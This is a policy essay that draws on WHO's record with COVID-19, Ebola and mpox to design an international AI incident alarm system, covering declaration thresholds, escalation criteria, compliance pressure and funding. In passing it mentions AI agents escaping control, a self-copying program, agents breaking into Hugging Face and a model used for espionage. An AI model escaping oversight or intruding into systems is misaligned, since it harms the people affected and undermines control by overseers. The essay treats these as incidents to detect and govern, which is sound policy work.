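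Els Torreele, who wrote the report, still thinks it is important to say when an outbreak is out of control, but thinks doing so that late is wasteful. Clark and Torreele would spend the money beforehand on local health care and research on neglected diseases.

The view that declaring an emergency is an admission of failure is persuasive for mpox. Applied generally, though, it could backfire, because officials who hold it will be slower to declare. It is also hard to reconcile with the Panel's 2021 advice to declare early as a precaution, since some of those declarations would come before anything had gone badly wrong.

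### What a delay costs

If infections double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. The Independent Panel thought WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. With a doubling time of six days, close to early estimates for the virus, 1,000 infections would have grown to about 2,500 during those eight days (2^(8/6) ≈ 2.5).

That figure is an upper limit on the effect of the eight-day delay. It assumes that growth would have continued unchecked without a declaration and stopped as soon as one came. But some cities acted before 30 January, and many governments did not act for weeks afterwards.

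The same formula shows why detection mattered more than the declaration in 2026. Reported cases roughly doubled in the ten days to 25 May, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). At that rate, cases would have multiplied by about 1.15 in the two days between confirmation and declaration, by 2 in the ten days between alert and confirmation, and by 128 in ten weeks of undetected spread. Actual growth was surely less regular, and better testing accounts for part of the increase in May, but the difference is too large for those errors to eliminate.

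Some AI incidents could grow much faster. If a self-copying program doubled the number of machines it controlled every six hours, it would control 256 times as many after an expert committee had deliberated for two days, provided enough machines were vulnerable. Other incidents do not grow this way. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and a quick alarm would then serve to warn likely victims. An AI agency would therefore need a way to send a warning within hours, even if declaring a full emergency took longer.

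### How certain to be before declaring

**Illustration 2: the threshold for an alarm.** Let *p* be the probability that an event is a real emergency, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the loss from missing a real emergency. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pL*. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Declaring is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

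*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 50 times *C*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The Independent Panel recommended that WHO declare emergencies on the precautionary principle where warranted, as with respiratory infections, and publish objective criteria for declaring them. Such infections can spread widely while officials are still gathering proof, which does far more harm than some unnecessary preparation. If a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, waiting until an emergency is more likely than not would be waiting far too long.

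However, an agency that declared an emergency every time the probability was exactly 2% would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one, and governments would soon stop listening. The formula doesn't account for this, because it applies only when an alarm prevents the whole loss. If governments became so sceptical that an alarm prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to *C* / (*C* + 0.1*L*), or about 17%, which is about eight times as high.

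There is little direct evidence of how fast trust declines. Nishtar (2026) notes in *Ebola shows us the importance of resilience as much as response* that Directors-General have declared only nine PHEICs, three of which began in eastern DRC. Critics widely called only one of the nine, the 2009 influenza emergency, a false alarm. WHO has more often been slow to declare emergencies. During the Ebola epidemic that began in DRC in 2018, the Emergency Committee advised against a PHEIC three times before it supported one in July 2019.

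A false alarm also hurts some more than others. Most governments lose some money and staff time, but the country at the centre of the alarm may lose its flights and tourists. Similarly, an AI company might lose customers over an incident that turned out to be a software bug. A low threshold for declaring an emergency would then discourage the early reports the agency depends on. Declaring early as a precaution is much easier to defend if the agency uses the first alarm to ask people to check their systems, without inviting them to punish whoever reported the problem.

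Graded alarms could achieve this. An agency might issue a low-level alert at a probability of 2% and save its highest alarm for when it is closer to certain. In 2021, Wieler's committee proposed a lower step, a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events that need urgent attention but do not meet the definition of a PHEIC. WHO's members instead added the pandemic emergency above the PHEIC. That helps communicate the worst cases, but it doesn't help a committee member who thinks it is too early to declare a PHEIC but irresponsible to say nothing.

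Graded alerts can go wrong too. In 2009 WHO used six pandemic phases based on how far a virus had spread, and it moved to the highest in June even though most patients recovered easily. The public took the top phase to mean a deadly disease. The United States had a five-colour scale for terrorism from 2002 to 2011, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. An AI agency should rate spread and severity separately and attach different actions to each grade, because there is no reason to have a higher grade if nobody has to do anything different when it is declared. At a low grade, the agency might ask developers to search their logs for a particular pattern, while at the highest it might ask governments to have similar systems suspended.

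### Criteria for an AI emergency

Gomez and colleagues have drafted eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor of this?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems? The framework adds none of its own.
3. Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of a system? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
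4. Does the incident share a root cause with others within a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach either of the top two levels on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

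The result is "escalate" if governments need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is necessary. "Alert" gives the framework the intermediate level that the COVID-19 committee wanted.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. They escalated five, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries, and discarded three. The other two produced alerts. In one of these, researchers had found an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes.

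One of the discarded cases shows a weakness in the framework. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but the case was dropped at the first question because nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part. Investigators often learn the cause last. In Ituri, the first laboratory tests found no Ebola, and an official who insisted on a confirmed cause would have ended the investigation. When the possible harm is grave, an unknown cause should lead at least to an alert. Applying the third criterion first would fix most of this problem.

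The severity scale also leaves a lot to judgement. When the researchers applied measurable descriptions, neither the sexualised deepfakes made with Grok nor psychological harm among chatbot users reached the fourth level in any single category. They escalated both anyway because the combined harm was plainly serious. That is sensible, but a committee under pressure from a company could use the same scale to decide not to escalate.

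Ten cases are also too few to show how often the criteria would raise false alarms, and all ten had already attracted attention. A better trial would include a few hundred routine reports from developers, most of them trivial, and count how many would be sent to governments under the criteria.

The same project looked for reasons why existing laws miss incidents. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, identify three:

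- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** This is the flaw in California's rule on stolen weights, and it applies equally to a user who seeks help with a weapon. By the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to intervene.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Manipulation and psychological harm may look minor in any one conversation and serious across a million.
- **Thresholds that nobody can test quickly.** The EU's AI Act counts an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations as a serious incident, but an engineer with a deadline of a few days has no practical way to establish one.

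An agency can fix untestable thresholds by choosing measurable substitutes beforehand. Under EU rules, banks and other financial firms assess an incident by how many clients it affects, how long it lasts and how many member states it reaches. Precise thresholds can still be badly chosen. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both the casualty and damage thresholds California sets for catastrophic risk.

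The full paper by Gomez and colleagues adds a fourth problem, harm that has no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an agency treated this as an emergency, the emergency would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise above an agreed baseline, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. However, companies hold the data needed to set the baseline, and a company that set its own could make it high enough to avoid an alarm. Ordinary regulation may suit such harms better than an alarm system.

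### Who should declare it

Letting a single official declare an emergency is the quickest option. Tedros declared one in 2026 within two days of laboratory confirmation, and in 2022 he declared one over mpox even though the experts could not agree. But a single official is vulnerable to political pressure. Chan's staff worried in 2014 about offending three small West African governments, and the head of an AI agency would have to consider offending the United States or China, which are far more powerful.

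Experts can add knowledge and credibility, but a committee tends to wait for agreement, which took eight days in January 2020. Conflicts of interest would also be worse in AI than they were in influenza, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. The agency should at least publish members' names and interests from the first day. A short public statement from any member who disagrees would also help governments see how close the decision was.

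A vote of states is a poor way to issue a warning. Delegates would need instructions from their capitals before voting, and the country whose company caused the incident would lobby against the declaration or demand a veto. The Security Council's record on Iran and Syria gives little reason to expect better on AI. A vote would give the declaration more political weight, which might be worth having if it obliged countries to act.

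An automatic trigger removes the lobbying, but its thresholds can be badly set. After the West African epidemic, the World Bank created an insurance scheme that would pay out when an outbreak passed fixed thresholds. For Ebola, it required at least 250 deaths, including 20 in a second country. The epidemic that began in DRC in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all of them were in DRC, so the insurance paid nothing. For COVID-19, the conditions were not met until 31 March 2020, two months after WHO declared a PHEIC. The designers had written the thresholds to protect investors from having to pay too readily.

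Automatic triggers work better for warnings, where a mistake does less harm. An AI agency could be required to alert every member government within hours of a credible report that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights or that a developer had lost control of a system, so nobody at the agency would have to decide whether to risk offending anyone. The agency's head would then have 48 hours to decide whether to declare an emergency and would have to publish the reasons either way. Experts could advise, but the deadline would hold even if they disagreed. States could vote to end an emergency but not to prevent one from being declared.

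## Getting governments to act after the alarm

WHO's Director-General declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, but most governments carried on much as before. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February "a lost month" because governments could still have curbed the epidemic then and mostly did not try. Governments could also fail to act on an AI agency's alarm, even if the agency had prompt reports and declared an emergency quickly.

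### February 2020

When WHO declared the emergency, it knew of 98 cases outside China. Its Emergency Committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, and traced their contacts. A few governments were already doing this, some before they had any cases, but most waited until March. By 11 March, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases, about 37,000 of them outside China. The reported count outside China had doubled roughly every five days since the declaration, partly because of wider testing.

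Governments that waited broke no rule. The IHR set out what a government must do before a PHEIC, such as assess an event and notify WHO, but a PHEIC does not oblige any state to act. The rules are aimed more at stopping governments from doing too much. The committee's advice on 30 January included a recommendation against travel restrictions.

The Panel gives two explanations for the inaction. Many governments did not grasp how serious the threat was or know how to respond. Others were unsure how bad the virus would be, and "wait and see" looked less damaging than closing things down. These problems need different remedies. The Panel recommended that WHO specify, on the day it declares a PHEIC, what action is needed and by whom. Such instructions help governments that do not know what to do, but they do much less for governments that understand the danger and hope it will pass.

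Uncertainty can also stop people from cooperating when they want to. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must pay enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, because each player expects the others to hold back. Governments were in a similar position in February 2020, and developers would be too if an AI agency asked them all to suspend a profitable product over a danger that nobody had measured.

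Some governments that wanted to act lacked the means. In early February, WHO warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits, and by April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical goods. An AI agency's members could similarly lack people who can investigate a compromised network, since most of these specialists work for a few companies in a few countries.

In the Panel's comparison of 28 countries, those that tried to stop the virus outright did well, including China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Most of them ran the response from one centre. Successful countries found cases quickly, traced contacts, provided places to isolate and gave people financial support so that they could stay at home. No single measure, such as compulsory masks or closed schools, was enough, and wealth did not guarantee success. The countries with the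 worst results played down the threat, ignored scientific advice and did not coordinate their national and local authorities.

These patterns are not proven causes. Several of the successful countries had also rebuilt their emergency systems in response to their experience of SARS in 2003. Governments have no comparable experience of an AI emergency. An agency should therefore assume that most of them will not know what to do, and should specify in its alarm what action is needed and who must take it. For a stolen model, that might mean asking cloud companies to search for copies and telling hospitals and power companies which software to patch that day.

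### Three kinds of non-compliance

The complaint that governments ignored the IHR covers failures with quite different causes.

Many countries never built the core capacities. By 2014, two years after the original deadline and after an extension, only 64 of the 196 states parties had told WHO that they had met the requirement. *Health security capacities in the context of COVID-19 outbreak* (Kandel, Chungong and colleagues, 2020) examined the reports of 182 countries. It rated 104 (57%) as ready to deal with a new infectious disease, and found that 60 (33%) were at the lowest two of five levels for their capacity to respond. Governments had scored themselves, so the true position was probably worse.

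Governments also imposed travel and trade measures that went beyond WHO's advice. Fifty-eight countries, about three in ten, did so over Ebola, according to Rhymer and Speare's *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017). During COVID-19 almost every country eventually restricted travel. The IHR allow stricter measures that have a scientific basis, so the clearer breach is failing to give WHO the reasons for them. In early February 2020 WHO knew of 72 countries with travel restrictions, but only 23 had officially reported them.

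Compliance with WHO's travel advice is an imperfect measure of success. Singapore, Vietnam and New Zealand all restricted arrivals from China in the first days of February, against that advice, and the Panel later counted all three among its good examples. Closing borders was probably not enough by itself. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would only modestly affect the epidemic unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half. An AI agency could also give advice that does not suit every member. It should ask any government that departs from its advice to explain why, and should change the advice if the explanation is good.

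Withheld information is the hardest failure to count, because a government that successfully hides an event leaves no record of it. The best figure comes from Packer and colleagues' survey, in which 28% of focal points usually missed the 24-hour limit. But that figure measures lateness, and officials who had concealed an outbreak would be unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

The Center for Global Development says that WHO has too little recourse against governments that fail to share information. WHO has publicly criticized at least one such government, although the Center says WHO's structure makes naming and shaming "nearly impossible". In September 2019, WHO announced that Tanzania had not provided details of a suspected Ebola death, despite several requests. Tanzania replied that it had no Ebola. In the spring of 2020, the same government stopped publishing its COVID-19 figures,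 and it resumed only after a new president took office in 2021. One case proves little, but it suggests that a leader who does not mind international criticism can keep withholding information.

A country without a laboratory needs money and training to build one, and threats will not help. Travel bans are often popular at home, so the agency has to offer ministers something else they can do. Dealing with concealment requires independent sources of information and some consequence for governments that are caught. An AI agency that recorded only a single "compliance" score could not tell these three problems apart.

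### Why preparedness scores missed

Before COVID-19, governments could consult several measures of how ready each country was for a health emergency. States parties graded themselves every year for WHO, and the world average was 64 out of 100. Outside experts also graded countries that invited them, in Joint External Evaluations, and 98 countries had volunteered by 2021. Researchers outside government compiled the Global Health Security Index from public information. The Panel concluded that none of these rankings predicted how well countries would do against COVID-19. The United States had the highest overall score on the index but scored zero for public confidence in government, a warning that readers of the overall ranking would have missed.

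*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) tested the scores more thoroughly. It estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, instead of relying on official counts. It adjusted for factors outside a government's control, such as the age of the population, and then looked for links with preparedness scores, health care and social conditions. The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust, both between people and in government, was associated with lower infection rates. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented about 13%. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

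Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, after adjusting for age. Some of the researchers had helped to build the index, but they make a fair point that countries with weak health systems fail to count many deaths and so look more successful than they were. The scores probably contain some useful information about capacity, but a minister in January 2020 could not have used them to tell which countries would cope.

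One reason is that the scores mostly recorded whether a country had laws, laboratories, plans and trained staff. They gave little indication of whether a president would listen to the laboratory staff. Self-assessment is another problem, because an official who reports a weakness may embarrass a minister, and nobody discovers an inflated score until an outbreak.

Scores for AI safety are open to the same objections. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives developers letter grades, and in 2025 no company got better than a C+. Much of the evidence for such grades comes from published policies and companies' own answers. OpenAI had a published safety framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so giving credit for having a framework would have raised its score. Drills would be a better basis for scoring. An assessor could telephone a company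 or a ministry at night, report a simulated theft of model weights, and measure how long it took to find someone with authority to shut a system down.

Even with drills, the scores will not be reliable predictors, because there are too few frontier developers to check the scores against actual results. Researchers with data from 177 countries still could not explain most of the differences in infection rates. An agency should therefore publish each test result separately, with its date, rather than combine the results into a ranking. The fact that a company took nine hours to revoke an agent's access is much more useful to a buyer or regulator than a grade of B-minus.

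### The remedies WHO's members tried

Most of the reforms since COVID-19 rely on coordination, advice or embarrassment.

| Remedy | Power over a government | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| National IHR Authority, from the 2024 amendments | None from outside. It coordinates ministries, with whatever authority its own government gives it. | A duty for most states parties since September 2025 |
| States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the IHR, from the same amendments | It can discuss problems, share good practice and encourage help. It cannot punish anyone. | Too new to have a record; it need meet only once every two years |
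| Joint External Evaluation | Outside experts publish scores, if the government invites them. | 98 countries by 2021 |
| Peer review of preparedness for every country, as the Panel proposed | Other governments would examine a country's readiness against WHO's targets. | Voluntary pilots in a few countries, including Thailand and the Central African Republic |
| Global Health Threats Council, as the Panel proposed | Heads of government would publish progress reports and steer preparedness money. | Never created |

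The implementation committee is the closest thing the IHR have to a compliance body, and its terms show that its members had little desire for one. All states parties belong to it, and the text describes its work as consultative, non-adversarial and non-punitive. It may still be useful to a country that wants help, but a government that hid an outbreak would have little to fear from it. A country may also name its existing focal point as its National IHR Authority, so some governments could satisfy the new rule just by changing an office's title.

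The Threats Council would have been more powerful. It would have met at the level of presidents and prime ministers, reported to the UN General Assembly, and guided spending from a new fund of $5–10 billion a year, which could release up to $100 billion in a pandemic. After Ebola, Kikwete's panel had already asked for a high-level council on health crises. A UN task force then recommended a time-limited monitoring mechanism instead, which led to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018. The board writes reports, and the heads of WHO and the World Bank appoint its members.

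Governments have turned down the council twice, so a designer of an AI agency should not count on getting one. A council for AI might not achieve much anyway. Its grants would give it influence over poorer countries, but not over the United States and China, which matter most for AI and would not need the money.

### What could put pressure on AI developers and their governments

Peer review would suit governments better than companies. Officials from several countries could examine how another country supervises its developers and run a joint exercise during the visit. Peer review is cheap, and the officials learn from one another. But they tend to be polite, because the country they are reviewing will help review theirs the next year. The agency should therefore publish the findings and return after a fixed period to check for changes. Without these steps, peer review would mainly help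 governments that already wanted to improve.

Published ratings can cover a company whose government refuses to take part, because anyone may publish an opinion. Their effect depends on whether somebody with money acts on them. An insurer that raised a company's premiums after a failed drill would do more to change the company's behaviour than a dozen critical newspaper articles.

**Market consequences** have the best record, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the case to study. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Assessors from other member countries visit a country and grade whether its laws meet FATF's 40 recommendations and how well those laws work. A country with poor results normally gets about a year to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring,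 known as the grey list, and agree an action plan with deadlines. South Africa joined that list in February 2023 and left in October 2025 after completing 22 actions. FATF puts the worst cases on a blacklist, which in 2025 held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and asks its members to take protective measures against them.

When the Financial Action Task Force lists a country, banks do most of the enforcing. They check customers from that country more closely, which makes payments slower and loans more expensive. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries passed laws against financing terrorism sooner than unlisted countries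 did.

Countries find it easier to pass laws than to make them work. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed satisfactorily met its technical standards, up from 36% in 2012, but its scores for effectiveness were much lower. As with the preparedness scores, doing well on paper did not mean doing well in practice, although FATF at least grades the two separately. Listing a country also does harm, since banks may drop charities and ordinary customers to avoid the expense of checking them.

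The larger difficulty for AI is that such a list would put little pressure on the United States or China, which control the chips, models and markets that others need. FATF works because nearly every country needs access to banks in the countries that founded it. Those founders have much less to fear from a list. In 2016 FATF found that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country stayed off the grey list because its overall results were good enough. An AI list could still put pressure on other countries that host data centres or resell computing power.

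Listing individual companies is more promising. American developers want customers in Europe, Japan and India, where public agencies could refuse to buy from a listed company. Banks and hospitals could also refuse, perhaps because their insurers insisted. The grounds for listing would have to be narrow. If a company were listed because it had reported an incident, other companies would stop reporting theirs. FATF does not list countries for catching money launderers, and an AI agency should list companies only for conduct such as refusing access, missing a reporting deadline or failing to make a promised repair.

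**Response plans filed in advance** most directly address what went wrong in February 2020. In Mengesha's proposed registry, an independent panel with rotating members would write a set of scenarios. Each participating company or agency would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The filings would be dated and in a standard form, so the registry could compare them and point out gaps, such as two parties each relying on the other to act first. Outsiders might see the scenarios but not the detailed plans.

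Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if its own trigger occurred and it did nothing. Mengesha acknowledges that the scheme could fail if the scenarios miss the real danger, if companies file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, or if everyone mistakes a full registry for real preparation. He also thinks a global version is unrealistic for now, and would start within single countries or between allies.

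The bond is the most original part and the hardest to run. Somebody has to establish that the trigger occurred, which raises the same problems of access to a company's records. A company that chose its own trigger could also set it too high ever to be met. The registry should therefore set a few minimum triggers, including confirmed theft of model weights and a formal declaration by the agency.

Governments need to file plans at least as much as companies do. If each government had stated in 2019 what it would do within a week of a PHEIC declaration, the plans would not have been binding, but a minister who preferred to wait would have had to explain why the country was ignoring its own plan. An AI agency could ask each member for a one-page plan stating who would answer its call, which systems the government could order offline, and under what law. It could then test a few of the answers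 every year.

### The White House accord

The United States already has promises to measure against these ideas. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out four duties. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should make sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

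The accord included no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
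| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask six companies for the name of their auditor. But Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The list does not include publishing the auditors' findings, and the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

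The auditor is the accord's weakest part. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them, or agree to examine so little that a good report would mean nothing. Desai runs a company that sells these assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism still holds. The task force agreed on five deadlines, so it could also have agreed on a definition of a qualified, independent auditor.

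The accord sets no consequence for a breach. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that announced an audit and never had one might face a claim for deceiving its customers, but only if a regulator decided to bring it. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, buyers could put some pressure on companies to comply. If federal agencies bought AI only from companies that had published a completed audit, a company that missed the deadline would lose those sales, and Congress would not have to pass a law.

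Even if all six companies complied fully, the four duties would not cover what the other five should do when one reports that its agents have escaped or that someone has stolen its weights. The IHR have the same gap. The duties concern a company's own models and controls, which makes them the equivalent of the IHR's core capacities. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use one meeting to write down what each would do in the first 48 hours after such a warning.

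## Keeping the agency funded, independent and supported by its members

WHO relies on the governments it monitors to fund it and to let it enter their territory. Those governments also choose its head, and any of them can stop paying. An AI agency would have the same problems, and it would also oversee companies far richer than itself.

### Where WHO's money comes from

WHO's members pay compulsory fees, called assessed contributions, on a scale based mainly on national income. Most of its other income is voluntary, and donors usually specify how WHO must spend it. WHO took in $3.1 billion in 2025, 83% of it voluntary, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Only 8% of the voluntary money for its programmes came without narrow conditions. Over 2024 and 2025, the fees covered 17% of the base budget, which pays for WHO's regular work and excludes polio eradication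 and emergency appeals.

Before the United States left WHO, it was the largest donor at $958 million, followed by the Gates Foundation ($689 million), the vaccine alliance Gavi ($500 million) and the European Commission ($412 million), according to The Independent. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that the Gates Foundation is now the largest single funder. China pays the largest membership fee, but its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

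Earmarked gifts let donors choose WHO's priorities. More than half of the $5.5 billion that the Gates Foundation gave between 2000 and 2024 went to polio and vaccine projects, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. Those are good causes, and WHO would have done less without the money. But a subject that no large donor favours becomes a "pocket of poverty" in the budget, according to researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. Tedros used the same phrase in February 2026 and gave emergency preparedness as one example, UN News (2026) reported.

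Donors can easily neglect alarm work because most of it consists of ruling out possible threats. WHO assessed about 5.4 million signals of possible health events during 2024 and 2025 and verified about 693 threats, according to its *End of Biennium Results Report 2024-2025*. An AI agency would also spend most of its time on reports that turned out not to be threats, so it would need steady funding for permanent staff.

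### The promise of higher fees

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response recommended in 2021 that members' fees cover two-thirds of WHO's base budget. A working group of WHO's members agreed that the existing funding model was unsustainable, but several governments wanted to see reforms before they paid more. Devex's *No consensus on WHO assessed contribution increase* quotes an American official as saying that the United States first wanted to "better understand" WHO's funding and decision-making.

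In May 2022, members compromised on a target of 50% by the 2030–31 budget, according to WHO (2022). They have since raised the fees twice, by 20% each time. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China was one of two countries to oppose the second rise at a board meeting, but the World Health Assembly approved it in May 2025.

The share of WHO's budget covered by membership fees has hardly moved so far. WHO put fees at 16% of its approved budget for 2020–21, and they covered 17% of its base budget in 2024–25. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but both are far below half. The main reason is that a higher fee raises no money if a member does not pay it. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the unpaid fees for 2025, and 46 other members also failed to pay theirs within the year. WHO had to take back fee money it had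 already assigned to programmes. It can suspend the vote of a member that owes fees, and nine countries had lost their vote this way as of May 2026, but the penalty does little to deter a government that is leaving.

The share of WHO's base budget covered by membership fees may now rise only because the budget has shrunk. WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Fees that would have covered 17% of the larger budget cover about 21% of the smaller one. Governments are due to decide on the next fee increase in May 2027.

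Still, Tedros told WHO's board that the organisation would have been "in a far worse situation" without the fee increases, and he is probably right. Fees are the only large part of WHO's income that a donor cannot redirect to a project of its choice. An AI agency should start with a high share of compulsory fees, because WHO's experience suggests that members are slow to raise it later.

### Did WHO defer to China?

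On 28 January 2020 Tedros met Xi Jinping in Beijing and afterwards praised China's openness and the commitment of its leaders. When he declared the emergency two days later, he said China was setting a new standard for outbreak response. His staff had been much less impressed in private. The recordings that the Associated Press obtained show that Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, feared a repeat of SARS and wanted to press China harder for data. Critics conclude that WHO misled other governments to avoid offending a powerful member.

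Money explains little of this. The United States gave WHO roughly ten times as much as China did in 2018 and 2019. But WHO depended on China for data and permission to visit, which no other country could supply, and higher fees would not have changed that.

WHO's defenders reply that cooperation was the only way to get information, and that a public quarrel might have ended the briefings. The meeting in Beijing led to an agreement on a visit by international experts. They toured China, including Wuhan, with Chinese colleagues from 16 to 24 February and produced the most detailed account then available of how the disease behaved.

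The SARS epidemic is evidence that WHO had the option of criticising a member state in public. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, did so in 2003, when she criticised China for its slowness. Within weeks China had dismissed its health minister and Beijing's mayor and was reporting many more cases. But a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had also told the press about hidden cases, so nobody can say how much Brundtland's criticism achieved.

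The defence excuses silence about China's conduct, but it is a much weaker excuse for praise that WHO's own experts doubted, because other governments were using WHO's statements to judge how far to trust the Chinese figures. An AI agency that needed a company's logs would face the same temptation to praise the company. It could avoid commenting on the company's behaviour and still mark every published fact as verified, as the company's claim, or as something it had asked to check but could not. It would also help to have different officials negotiate access and write the public assessment.

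### A single seven-year term

The Panel wanted the Director-General and WHO's regional directors to serve a single seven-year term. A head who cannot be re-elected has less reason to please member governments. WHO's members did not adopt the idea. They re-elected Tedros unopposed in May 2022 under the existing rule, which allows two five-year terms, and are due to elect his successor by May 2027.

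The historical evidence for the proposal is mixed. When Brundtland confronted China, she had already announced that she would not seek re-election, which fits the Panel's theory. But Margaret Chan was in her second and last term when she waited too long to act on Ebola in 2014, so hopes of re-election cannot explain that delay.

Limiting the head to a single term is worth copying and would cost an AI agency nothing. But it would create a problem, because a head who cannot stay will look for another job, and frontier developers pay better than anyone else in the field. The rules should bar the head and senior staff from working for those companies for some years after they leave. The agency could compensate them with a pension or by continuing their salary for a period.

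### How the United States left

Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had first given notice in July 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it. In the new order, Trump accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and failing to show independence from its members' political influence, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. The order also took American negotiators out of the talks on the Pandemic Agreement (Morich, Greenup and colleagues, 2025, in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*).

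The US withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, then accused WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan in late 2019, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026). "Ignoring" is too strong, since WHO asked China about the outbreak the day after Taiwan's email arrived. But WHO excludes Taiwan from membership, and Beijing's objections have kept Taiwan out of the annual assembly since 2017, so the broader complaint about political influence has some basis.

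The American exit has made WHO more dependent on the donors who remain. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years. 林 reported that seventeen months later there was still no public record of specific payments.

WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that it first paid what it owed for the current year. The United States gave notice but had still not paid its arrears in May 2026. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) called the withdrawal "self-declared" that month. WHO has no means of collecting the debt, whatever the legal status of the withdrawal.

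#### What WHO lost

Swissinfo put the immediate loss at about $600 million by the end of 2025. The United States had supplied nearly a fifth of WHO's budget and 34% of its money for health emergencies in 2024–25. WHO expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026, a cut of 22%.

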